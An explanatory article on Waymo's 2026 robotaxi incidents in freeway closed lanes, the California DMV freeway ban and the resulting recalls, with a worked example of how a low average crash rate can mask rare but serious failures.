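| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area; Waymo then pauses freeway rides |
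| June | Waymo recalls 3,871 cars to update their software |
| 29 July | Freeway rides resume, starting in Phoenix |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a construction closure on US Highway 101 |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280; Waymo tightens the limits on where its system operates |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter a coned-off work area |
| 11 November | California's DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways; Waymo pauses freeway rides in every market |
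| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls |

The California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling the service an "imminent hazard to public safety". It will lift the ban only after Waymo shows that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo still offers rides on city streets and tests on freeways with people behind the wheel.

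Both November recalls cover all 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo had not finished the remedy by the end of the month. The other concerns police officers directing traffic. In May, a Waymo car stopped correctly for an officer's hand signal, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from the car's sensors. The car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. Waymo completed an update for this fault on 6 November.

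The evidence suggests that at least some of the cars in closed lanes did not recognise that anything was wrong. According to Tiền Phong's description of the recall documents, eight cars failed to correctly identify closed lanes marked by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles between 1 October and 6 November. The system could then continue at high speed. No request for remote assistance appears in these accounts, although Waymo had given confusing cones as an example of when a car might send one.

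Failure to recognise the closure may not explain every case. The June recall listed another possible cause, "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". A car might have recognised the cones but made the bad choice to steer between them to avoid something else. Waymo's public statements do not show how many cars made each kind of mistake. The car on Interstate 280 presumably detected the patrol cars as vehicles, since it tried to get around them, but did not respond to their holding back traffic.

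During the power cut in San Francisco, cars requested help at junctions they could usually cross by themselves. This was nearly the opposite of the problem on the freeways, where cars carried on when they should have stopped or asked for help.

Waymo tightened its limits on 6 November, but three more cars entered a work area three days later. A rule that excludes closed lanes works only if the car can recognise them. A ban on all freeways is easier to follow because the car needs only its position and a map, but passengers lose the service even on freeways with no construction.

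### A good average and rare failures

Waymo's overall safety record is good. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November. Waymo puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95% (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The Los Angeles Times found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026).

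A fleet can have this record and still handle some rare situations badly, because an average gives little weight to situations that make up few of the miles:

average rate = (share of ordinary miles × rate there) + (share of rare miles × rate there)

As a hypothetical example, suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles in all conditions. A driverless fleet has 0.17 per million in ordinary conditions, but 100 per million in a rare situation that makes up one mile in 10,000. Its average is

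(0.9999 × 0.17) + (0.0001 × 100) ≈ 0.18 per million miles

The fleet has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall, even though it is 100 times as dangerous as they are in the rare situation. Over 270 million miles, it would have about 49 injury crashes, only about 3 of them in the rare situation. An analyst looking at the total would probably not notice the weakness.

Crash rates also leave out failures that do not end in a crash. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 closed-lane entries in October and November, so those entries would not raise its injury rate. Eleven are too few to show that such entries are safe. If each carried the same independent risk, a crash risk as high as 24% per entry would still be consistent with this record at 95% confidence. Crash rates would also leave out the ambulance delay in San Francisco.

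The analysis includes only about half a year of public freeway rides and ends before the autumn incidents, so it is much better evidence about city streets than about freeway construction zones.

Cars in a fleet also share software, so one weakness can affect many of them, whereas one human driver's confusion doesn't spread to every other driver. Seven Waymo cars drove into closed lanes on the same day in May. A single update can also correct a fault in every car, if the update works. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether a 2025 update had failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

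None of this proves that Waymo's cars are worse than people at handling closed lanes, since human drivers enter them too. A fair comparison would need the number of closures each group encountered and the number each entered. Waymo has reported how many closures its cars entered in October and November, but not how many they passed correctly.
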